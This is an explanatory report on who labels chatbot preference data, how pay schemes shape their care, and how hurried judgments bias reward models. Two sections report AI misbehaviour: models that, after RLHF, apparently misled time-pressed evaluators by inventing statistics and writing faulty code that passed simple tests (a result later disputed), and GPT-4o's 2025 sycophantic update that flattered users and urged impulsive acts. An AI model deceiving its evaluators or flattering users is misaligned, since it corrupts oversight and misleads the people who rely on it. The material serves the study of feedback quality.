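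A third of these respondents lived in Portugal and only 12% in France. The researchers suggest that this kind of work is especially common in Portugal, and another study supports this. But the researchers set quotas by language, so their country figures cannot show where Europe's workers live. The share of women also varied between platforms. With a very similar questionnaire, the same research network found that women made up 40% of Spanish workers on Microworkers and Clickworker, and 56% of workers on a French platform in 2018.

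A much larger European survey also found a highly educated workforce. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on research by Ter Hoeven, whose team posted a short questionnaire as a task on several platforms and received more than 5,000 responses. Ter Hoeven said many workers, such as migrants and people caring for relatives, were at some distance from the ordinary labour market.

For *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues collected questionnaires and interviews from 220 workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. They began the Spanish-language part as a paid task on Microworkers. French public research bodies and a Brazilian state foundation funded the research. Again, the workers were well educated, and many were in economic difficulty. Venezuelans joined international platforms in large numbers after their country's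 economy collapsed in the mid-2010s, and eventually made up nearly 75% of the workforce on some platforms.

Platforms and clients can also limit who gets the work. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) reports that one platform restricted Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international data projects. Tubaro and colleagues write that clients often reserve some of the best-paid tasks for certain countries and languages, usually favouring North America. A survey of everyone registered on a platform would therefore be a poor guide to who works on a particular project.

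Egypt had the most uneven gender balance. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports 639 complete responses to a 2024 survey, collected through tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker. Men made up 76% of the respondents, and 74% of respondents were between 18 and 34. Seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree. Many had worked on UHRS, a Microsoft platform where workers help improve AI models. Workers access it through vendors such as Clickworker.

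Research elsewhere in Africa has focused mainly on firms and working conditions. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a collaboration with a union of content moderators, combined desk research with a questionnaire answered by 81 people. It found moderation operations in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly serving North American and European clients. Its sample is too small and specialised to describe African annotators in general.

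| Survey | Sample | Recruitment | Funder | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 914 in the US, 2025 | Email to random Outlier annotators | Scale AI | 58% women; 84% with at least a bachelor's degree |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 in the US, 2025 | Social media and worker networks | Run by the two organisations | 52% women; 34% with a disability |
| Miceli and colleagues | 577 in nine European countries, 2024 | Paid task on Prolific | The Left in the European Parliament | 41% women; 67% with at least a bachelor's degree |
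| Tubaro and colleagues | 911 in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, 2021–23 | Paid task on Microworkers, for the first Spanish-language survey | French research bodies and a Brazilian state foundation | Well educated, often in economic hardship |
| Raymond and colleagues | 639 in Egypt, 2024 | Paid tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker | Not named | 24% women; 70% with at least a bachelor's degree |

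Averaging these figures into a typical annotator would be a mistake, because the samples come from different platforms and years, and nobody knows how much each group contributes to any given model. Workers across the regions tend to be highly educated, but the share of women ranges from a quarter to well over half.

### Experts in place of the open crowd

The vendors' shift towards credentialed professionals widens the range of knowledge among workers. A pharmacist should notice a dangerous answer about drug doses that a typical Mechanical Turk worker might miss. The shift also brings in people who would probably never have looked for five-cent tasks. Among the respondents to Scale AI's survey who had other work, almost half were in mid-career and nearly a third were in senior management or leadership.

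People without degrees were already underrepresented in the open crowd, and recruiting experts makes the imbalance worse. About two-thirds of the European open-crowd sample and 70% of the Egyptian one had at least a bachelor's degree. People without degrees make up 58% of the US workforce but only 16% of Scale AI's sample.

Much of the work these graduates do is not specialised. On Outlier, 52% of respondents contributed most to language, creative writing or generalist projects, compared with about 15% for biology, mathematics and coding together. When Oxford Economics asked which skills mattered most, 94% chose attention to detail and 39% chose subject expertise. A degree may help someone follow a long instruction document, but it doesn't make them a better judge of which of two condolence messages sounds kinder. A vendor that screens by degree for that sort of task loses other points of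 view and gains little knowledge.

Recruiting experts can widen the range of countries annotators come from while narrowing the range of their backgrounds. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, used annotators recruited by a vendor in India (56%), Nigeria (24%), Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The country shares are all multiples of 4%, so there may have been only 25 annotators. The researchers chose people from different parts of the world to capture a range of computer habits, and used both a technical and a non-technical pool. But the vendor generally looked for a bachelor's degree or higher even in the non-technical pool, where 40% of people had an engineering degree and another 27% had a Master of Science. These annotators were evaluating agents, not choosing between chatbot answers, but a preference project that recruited in the same way would also get people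 from several continents, almost all of them graduates.

On the older task platforms, a degree can seem like a disadvantage. Some of the Egyptian workers Raymond and colleagues interviewed thought they might get more work if they hid their qualifications, and one asked whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree. An expert vendor could hire that person because of the degree, provided the client accepts workers from Egypt.

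Unlike the expert vendors, companies such as Rapidata are recruiting from millions of app users without checking their education. That could bring back some of the people the expert vendors leave out, but mostly for quick judgments. Longer tasks, such as writing the rubrics that an AI judge applies to every answer, go to workers with credentials. People without degrees may therefore still supply many of the judgments but have little influence on the rubrics.

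## What the pay rewards

Most annotators do this work for money, so the way requesters and vendors pay them affects how carefully they choose. A developer wants each person to read both answers and report an honest preference, but common payment methods can make it more profitable to read less, or to pick the answer a checker is likely to pick.

### Twenty cents a comparison

On open task markets, requesters usually pay a piece rate, a fixed price for each task they accept. Suppose a comparison pays 20 cents, and a worker spends 60 seconds reading the answers and choosing, then 20 unpaid seconds finding the next task. Suppose also that the requester rejects 5% of the work. The worker completes 3,600/80 = 45 comparisons an hour and earns 45 × $0.20 × 0.95 = $8.55.

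If the worker halves the reading time, each comparison takes 50 seconds and the worker completes 72 an hour. Even if the requester now rejects 10%, the worker earns 72 × $0.20 × 0.90 = $12.96, or 52% more than by reading carefully. Rejections would have to reach about 41% before skimming paid less. A requester would struggle to reject that much preference data fairly, because the record doesn't show whether a choice was hasty or considered.

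A rejection loses the worker the 20 cents and also lowers their approval score, the share of their tasks that requesters accept. A job may require a score above 95%, for example. The worker who skims would fall below that and have to search longer among the remaining jobs. If the search time rose from 20 to 46 seconds, skimming would no longer pay. Approval scores therefore discourage careless work, but only where requesters can detect it. They also make any rejection alarming, fair or not, because platforms rarely give workers a way to dispute it.

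### What workers have earned

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used logs covering 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The logs came from a browser extension that showed workers what tasks paid per hour. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how the researchers treated overlapping tasks and the gaps between tasks. Only 4% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more tasks. About 13% of the tasks in the analysis paid nothing, mostly because the worker gave up before submitting. The workers had chosen to install the extension, so they may not have been typical.

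Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, measured unpaid work more closely. For a week, their software recorded 100 Mechanical Turk workers as they searched for tasks, watched for new postings from good requesters, checked their earnings and worked on tasks that timed out before they could submit. The median wage was $3.76 an hour when only paid time was counted and $2.83 when unpaid time was included. The researchers put unpaid work at 33% of workers' time, but the two wages fit better with a third of *paid* time, because $3.76/1.33 is $2.83. That is a quarter of the total, as in the 20-cent example. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a similar estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour.

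American annotators who work through vendors earn more. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who waited eight hours without pay would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. These figures may overstate the hardship because of how the survey recruited people.

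Pay in Kenya is much lower. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that data labellers there often earn a few dollars a day. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) cites earlier evidence that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour on work for OpenAI. The two figures are hard to compare because daily earnings also depend on how many hours of work people could get.

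### Hourly pay with a limit

Vendors often advertise hourly rates, which should remove the reward for rushing. But hourly rates also reward working slowly, so some vendors limit the time they will pay for. If a vendor pays $21 an hour for up to ten minutes per task, a task that takes 15 minutes earns $3.50, or $14 an hour. After the tenth minute, further reading earns nothing, and the worker faces the same choice as someone on a piece rate. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of those who worked to an estimated time said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

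Such limits are part of a lawsuit that former worker Steve McKinney brought against Scale AI in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny payments. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, from a law firm that represents employees, adds that the company allegedly docked pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that the complaint also accused Scale AI of giving workers too little time to write safety data, such as possible replies to questions about self-harm.

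The court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement, which covers people who did this work in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale AI denied liability, so the settlement doesn't establish how often it cut workers' pay. The dispute was over whether the workers were independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers, filed a similar case against Surge AI in May 2025 that includes claims for unpaid training. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports a similar Texas suit against Mercor on behalf of more than 30,000 people.

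Unpaid training matters for data quality because workers aren't paid for the time they spend reading the instructions. Someone who spends two unpaid hours on a long guide and then gets 100 hours of work at $21 an hour earns $20.59 an hour overall. If the project ends after ten paid hours, that falls to $17.50. Workers who expect projects to end suddenly therefore have less reason to study the guide.

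In November 2025, Mercor suddenly closed a project called Musen, which had involved thousands of contractors, and soon offered them places on another called Nova. The hourly rate fell from $21 to $16, according to Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Annotators who can lose their income this quickly have good reason to keep reviewers happy, even if that means hiding an unusual opinion.

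### Choosing what others will choose

A requester without a correct answer to check against may compare each annotator's choices with other people's, as OpenAI did when it chose annotators for InstructGPT. Rewarding agreement can catch careless workers, but it can also cost workers money when they give an honest minority opinion.

Suppose a requester pays a 10-cent bonus when an annotator's choice matches a randomly chosen annotator's. One annotator reads the two answers about splitting tomatoes and prefers B, the list of six causes, but thinks 70% of the others will choose A. By that estimate, reporting A earns an average bonus of 7 cents, and reporting B earns 3 cents. An annotator who wants the most money should report A whenever they expect more than half of the others to choose it.

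This distorts the reward model as well as the individual record. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a true split of 70 to 30 in favour of A corresponds to a gap of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 between the two answers' scores. If half of the people who prefer B report A instead, the split becomes 85 to 15 and the gap roughly doubles to 1.73. The developer would see a strong consensus and train the chatbot harder towards A.

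Agreement doesn't always have this effect, because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. An annotator who doesn't know which of two answers is more popular, but prefers B after reading both, should expect most other careful readers to prefer B too. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove that scoring annotators on agreement rewards honesty in a broad class of cases like this. They assume that no answer is the favourite before anyone reads it, and that people then see the true order of quality with some error. Each annotator ranks several answers, earning a point for every pair they put in the same order as another annotator and losing a point for every pair they put in the opposite order.

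These assumptions are reasonable if one answer contains a factual mistake that careful readers tend to notice. They are much weaker for tone or length. Someone who has done hundreds of comparisons may know that other annotators like long answers, and could profit from always choosing the longer one. To prevent coordinated choices, the paper proposes shuffling and rephrasing the answers before showing them to each person. This stops annotators from agreeing to pick the first answer, but they could still all pick the longer one.

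### Schemes that try to make honesty pay

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes, known as peer prediction, that reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original 2005 scheme, which treats each person's report as a forecast of another person's. The requester uses the first report to calculate the probability of each possible second report. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to what the second person actually said.

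In the tomato case, suppose people who prefer B expect 70% of others to choose A, while people who prefer A expect 90% to do so. The requester knows both figures.

| Report | Score if the other person picks A | Score if the other person picks B | Average score for someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | −0.76 |
| B | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | −0.61 |

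Reporting A scores slightly better than reporting B if the other person also picks A, but much worse if they pick B. A person who prefers B therefore does better by saying so, even though they still expect most people to pick A. The requester can add a constant so that every payment is positive. But the requester has to know the 70% and 90% figures in advance, and a developer who knew that much about each pair would have little need to buy the comparison.

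Bayesian truth serum gets this information from the annotators, who report their own choice and predict how others will choose. They earn more if their choice is more common than the crowd predicted, and they also earn something for accurate predictions. If the typical prediction is that 20% will choose B and 30% do, choosing B scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and choosing A scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People usually think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves, so someone who prefers B should expect B to beat the average prediction. The method assumes that people start with the same background beliefs and update them rationally. It also adds a forecasting task to every comparison, a burden that Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) set out to avoid in *Carrot and Stick*.

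Their scheme asks each person for one choice and uses a third answer, C, to set the payment. One annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. If the first annotator reports A, they therefore get a bonus when the second picks C and a penalty when the third picks C. Reporting B reverses the payments. If C beats B 60% of the time and beats A 40% of the time, and the bonus and penalty are both 10 cents, reporting A earns 2 cents on average, reporting B loses 2 cents, and clicking at random earns nothing.

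This works only if people's tastes are similar enough that an annotator's own preference is a guide to everyone else's. *Carrot and Stick* gives the example of someone who loves new technology but whose pay depends on two people who want a cheap, reliable phone. The technology lover may earn more by lying. The annotator who prefers B and already knows that most people prefer A is in the same position, so the scheme gives no guarantee in the case where rewarding agreement does the most harm.

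The researchers tested the scheme on an existing dataset of rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what it would have paid 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings and mostly came from the same parts of Japan. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Nobody worked for these payments, so the test can't show how people would respond to them. The researchers also compared honesty only with random answers, not with the more tempting strategy of naming whatever sushi most people like. The 2026 ranking scheme has had similar tests, on simulated data and the same sushi dataset.

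Many schemes guarantee only that honesty pays best on average, which may not be enough for a worker who must stay above a cutoff to keep the job. That worker might prefer a slightly lower average with less risk of a terrible score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. They found that no existing scheme naturally provided it without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers. The 2026 ranking scheme also provides it if its assumptions about quality hold.

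Developers can mix in questions with known answers and pay for accuracy on those, so they don't have to rely on other annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models this as a contract in which the company sees only an estimate of the annotator's quality. More known questions make the estimate better, but the annotator may also change their effort in response. Suppose a worker gets a $1 bonus for at least nine correct answers out of ten. A careful worker who is right 95% of the time earns the bonus 91% of the time, while one who is right 80% of the time earns it 38% of the time. Being careful therefore raises the expected bonus by about 54 cents. With a single known question, the same improvement in accuracy would raise it by only 15 cents.

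The bonus has to compensate annotators for the effort of extra care, which rises as work gets better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which applies a similar model to preference data, assumes that going from 95% to 96% quality takes more effort than earlier gains. The bigger limitation is that only some comparisons have known answers. An annotator who can recognise those comparisons could read them carefully and guess the rest. Even if nobody can recognise them, a bonus based on them rewards finding errors or following the company's standard, and gives annotators no direct reason to be honest about which of two good answers sounds warmer.

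### Does higher pay buy better judgments?

Raising the piece rate does not remove the reward for rushing. If the 20-cent comparison paid 40 cents, the careful worker would earn $17.10 an hour and the one who skims would earn $25.92. Skimming would still pay 52% more, and the difference in dollars would double. Higher pay can improve the work by giving workers more reason to keep the job, but only if the requester can tell who is working carefully.

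One experiment supports that explanation. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 workers to four payment schemes for a spot-the-difference picture task. Workers found more correct answers when they had higher base pay (p = 0.030) or received an unexpected bonus (p = 0.047). The researchers concluded that workers tried harder to make sure the requester accepted their work. Neither result would survive a strict correction for the six comparisons they made between groups, which would require p below about 0.008. But an earlier proofreading experiment in the same paper also found that higher pay improved quality.

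Other studies disagree. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a paper on a toolkit for collecting data about dialogue systems, lists one study in which higher pay improved quality and another in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell. It also lists three that found no effect, including one by Mason and Watts from 2009. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) argues that low pay still does damage, because workers who need rent money take bad jobs and skim the instructions to make the time worthwhile. This fits the arithmetic of piece rates, but it is an argument about motives, not an experimental result.

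Telling workers why a task matters may help a little. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked the centres of cells in images. Giving the task a meaningful purpose raised precise accuracy among American workers by 3.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and made no difference among Indian workers.

All of these tasks had answers that a researcher could score, so the experiments are decent evidence about whether pay makes people look harder but poor evidence about whether it makes them report a minority taste. For preference data, a developer might get more from paying for reading time and instructions than from doubling the pay per click.

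### Taking money out

Rapidata offers tasks in place of advertisements, arguing that people who receive no money have no reason to cheat. Removing pay does remove some bad incentives, since an app user doesn't need an approval score to pay the rent and gains little by guessing what a reviewer wants to hear.

But the user is still rewarded with a quicker return to the app. Suppose a comparison replaces a 30-second advertisement. Someone who reads for 12 seconds saves 18 seconds, while someone who taps after three saves 27. Rapidata's five-second penalty for answering too quickly would cut the faster person's saving to 22 seconds, so rushing would still save more time. Some apps also add their own rewards, such as the in-game currency in Zhou's experiment, but accuracy there was still low.

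In Rapidata's own test, its unpaid respondents made more mistakes than Prolific's paid participants. The two groups differed in much more than pay, so the result doesn't prove that money improved the answers, though it makes it hard to argue that removing pay is enough to produce careful answers.

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have a better reason to choose honestly, because they want a good answer, but they may still click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking them by showing replies from two models, one known to be better. Users who tend to prefer the better model's replies count as more reliable, and the developer can filter or weight each user's choices accordingly. This doesn't require paying users. But someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and the developer could discard a minority opinion that the user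 had no financial reason to hide.

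## Speed, multitasking and snap judgments

Piece rates reward annotators for finishing quickly, and many have something else open on the screen while they work. A requester usually sees only the choice and how long it took. Researchers have learned more by tracking workers' browsers, asking about their habits and, recently, tracking their eye movements. Most of the older studies looked at people doing surveys and data entry, so they show how workers divide their attention but not how that affects a comparison of two chatbot answers.

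### Leaving in the middle of a task

In an early experiment, Gould, Cox and Brumby (2013) paid 22 people from a university's participant pool £7 in vouchers to copy values from made-up prescriptions into an online form for about an hour. The software recorded every time someone switched to another window. The researchers warned participants that switching windows would reduce their pay, but later paid everyone in full. Thirteen of the 22 still switched at least once during the main trials, which took 32 minutes on average. The median participant switched six times, and one person switched 86 times. A typical absence lasted about 15 seconds.

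The same researchers later found that Mechanical Turk workers switched tasks every five minutes, as Lascau, Gould and colleagues (2019) note in *Monotasking or multitasking*. Frequent switching appeared to make the work worse, and a message encouraging workers to stay focused reduced the switching.

Lascau and colleagues tested whether workers switch tasks because they like to. They surveyed 317 experienced American workers and dropped 14 who contradicted themselves on reversed questions. A standard questionnaire scored each person's preference for multitasking from 14 to 70, with 42 meaning no preference. The researchers classed 60% of the workers as leaning towards multitasking, but the average score was only 38, about the same as in a study of undergraduates. During the survey, workers switched tabs 7.5 times on average, for 28 seconds at a time, and the longest absence was 11.5 minutes.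 Those who liked multitasking stayed away slightly longer, but the correlation was 0.14, so preference accounted for only about 2% of the variation in time away.

Crowd workers seem to multitask more than other research participants. Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, compared 848 Mechanical Turk workers with 84 people recruited on a Chicago campus and 98 members of the public in the city. Half of each group estimated how much of their time in studies they spent on bad habits, and the other half estimated this for the average participant. The table gives people's estimates for themselves.

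| Share of study time | Mechanical Turk | Campus | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking | 21.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| Leaving the page and coming back later | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Answering without really thinking | 8.6% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Starting without full attention to the instructions | 10.2% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Taking part while sleepy | 12.2% | 32.0% | 11.2% |

The true figures may be higher, because people chose a range, such as 21–30%, and the researchers recorded the bottom of it. Mechanical Turk workers estimated other workers' multitasking at 41% on average. The setting explains some of the difference, because the Chicago participants were describing studies in a laboratory, where it is harder to multitask. Despite their multitasking, the crowd workers didn't report more thoughtless answers than the other groups. Workers who spent more hours on the platform reported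 fewer such answers.

### Alarms and queues

Workers' preferences seem to explain little of the switching, so the way they get work may explain more. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019), in *The Perpetual Work Life of Crowdworkers*, interviewed 21 people who worked at least 35 hours a week on Mechanical Turk. These workers averaged 33 on the same questionnaire, so they leaned towards doing one thing at a time.

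All 21 workers used software that grabs tasks as soon as they appear, because the good ones disappear before anyone can read the description. The software fills a queue of up to 25 tasks and sounds an alarm when it adds one. Everyone described times when it grabbed far too many at once. They then had to stop work and decide which to keep, which could take several minutes, while the time limits kept running. In *Sometimes It’s Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train*, Lascău, Brumby and colleagues likewise argue that strict completion times and the need to be on call leave workers with much less control over their hours than platforms advertise.

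Workers did try to protect the tasks that needed concentration. One kept three or four image-tagging jobs open in separate windows because each new picture took a few seconds to load. Another, who regularly read long legal cases and had to remember who had accused whom of what, refused to pause a case for anything.

Comparing two long chatbot answers is more like reading the legal case than tagging images, because the annotator has to remember the first answer while reading the second. But comparisons can be in the same queue as image-tagging tasks, and annotators can be doing them while the same alarms go off.

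### What a hurried reader goes by

A careful comparison can take a long time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to make a simple choice between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. At 20 cents a comparison, someone working at that pace would earn $1.72 an hour, even with no unpaid searching. To earn $15 an hour, they would need about $1.75 a comparison.

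People can see some features of an answer without reading it. In the tomato example, a person who glances at the screen for three seconds can see that B is longer and has headings. They would have to read both answers to find out that A names the most likely cause, and they may have to look it up to know whether A is right. The less time people have, the more their choice depends on what they can see quickly.

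The best recent evidence on what annotators read comes from *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Mechanical Turk workers picked a topic, asked AI models at least three questions and, in 695 of the tasks, compared two answers side by side. The website used their webcams to estimate where they were looking, and logged this and the mouse position about ten times a second.

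On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and they read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. They read long answers slowly and spent more of their time near the top. Individuals varied a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read at all. These were the better workers, because the researchers had already removed 24 of the original 83 after checking how much of the text people had looked at and how well they could summarise the conversation.

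Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which answer each person preferred. Reward models that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%. The models could infer little about people's choices from the text alone, which is all that a normal preference pair contains. The improvement doesn't prove that the way people read determined what they chose, since people may linger over an answer they already like.

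The evidence that annotators favour longer answers is weaker than often assumed. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, found that people tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

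But training can magnify a small bias, because the chatbot can keep lengthening its answers as long as longer ones score higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers one of the human-labelled datasets NVIDIA uses, describes a likely case. A model trained with the English reward model began writing far longer answers than any the reward model had seen in training. The developers suspect that it was exploiting the English annotators' preference for longer replies. With a multilingual reward model, answers became slightly shorter.

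Formatting may matter as much as length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Longer answers tend to have more lists and bold text, so the study estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. The people who run the site acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some visitors may judge by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully. They add that a model that responds faster may also seem more reliable.

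This evidence doesn't settle whether favoring style is a bias, because the votes don't record people's reasons. Someone may vote for a recipe with bold type because it helped them find the key step, or because they noticed the bold type and nothing else.

### Confident mistakes

Judging an answer by its confident tone is a more dangerous shortcut, because the tone can hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. Overall quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), although better answers may simply have sounded more confident.

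In a companion experiment, some answers were decoys written for a different question. The annotators rated the decoy below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so they weren't all clicking at random. Spotting an answer about the wrong subject takes only a look at the screen, while checking a claim takes outside knowledge or a search. An attention check like this therefore catches people who aren't looking, but it doesn't show whether the others verified anything.

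In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people working under time limits approved wrong output from each model before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, while a model argued for one of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers paid more for correct decisions.

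| Task | Wrong output approved before RLHF | Wrong output approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly improved at the tasks but had become more persuasive, for instance by inventing statistics or arguing more consistently for the wrong choice. Some of their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators had time to write.

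A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenges this result. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran only one of the experiments, and found no evidence for the original claim. The other experiments are in doubt but have not been refuted, and the table is no longer good evidence of what ordinary RLHF does.

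Evaluators did poorly even when judging the model before RLHF, and that result doesn't depend on the disputed training. They were wrong on 41% to 43% of the two-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. But Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of haste from the difficulty of the questions.

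Researchers have continued to raise this concern since the models of 2023 and 2024. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that annotators may give too much weight to good writing when an answer contains many factual statements. It proposes giving an AI judge tools for checking the answers, which often but not always improved the judge's agreement with known correct labels.

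### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Readers also easily notice when a response agrees with them, and they enjoy rewarding it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

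OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

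Changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose the original rewards put a candid reply three points ahead of a flattering one, and each of four changes gives the flattering reply one more point. Any single change leaves the candid reply two points ahead, but all four put the flattering reply one point ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,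 which took about 24 hours.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will look good both in training and in the test afterwards.

Inattention is only part of the problem with such ratings. A user who asks whether to quit a job can read an encouraging reply carefully and tap thumbs-up months before finding out whether the advice was good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The ratings also come from a small minority of users, only 1–3% according to an estimate cited by Chang and colleagues.

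OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. So although the ratings likely contributed, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

### Judgments that survive a hurry

Completion time is a poor measure of care, so deleting the fastest answers is an unreliable way to remove hasty ones. The recorded time includes time spent in other windows, so a worker who reads for 15 seconds and answers email for 45 has the same time as one who reads for a full minute. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and made more mistakes. A minimum time doesn't guarantee reading either. Chang and colleagues required people to spend at least 90 seconds on the question-and-answer page, and some still barely looked at the text.

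Quick answers can also be good ones. A few seconds are enough to choose between a reply that refuses a reasonable request and one that helps, or to judge many pictures. In Rapidata's own test, app users mostly matched images to text correctly, and majority votes removed nearly all the remaining mistakes. The test didn't isolate the effect of speed, which would require showing the same people the same pictures with and without a time limit. But the result suggests that hurried answers can be useful when everything that matters is visible at a glance.

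Extra voters made up for careless taps in Rapidata's results because errors on simple pictures mostly cancel out, but errors don't cancel when hurried people all use the same shortcut. Suppose answer B looks better than A but contains one serious error, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. People who read a third of B have a one-in-three chance of finding the error and choosing A, and the rest choose B. With nine such readers, the majority picks A only about 14% of the time, which is worse than a single reader would do, while a majority of nine careful readers would nearly always pick A.

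Hosking and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it contained a factual error. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Annotators can agree and still be wrong, but the gap is consistent with factual errors taking more effort to spot.

Matters of taste may have no right answer, so researchers can check only whether people make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, this rate would result if each choice had a 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference, because two choices would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With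 so few people and comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

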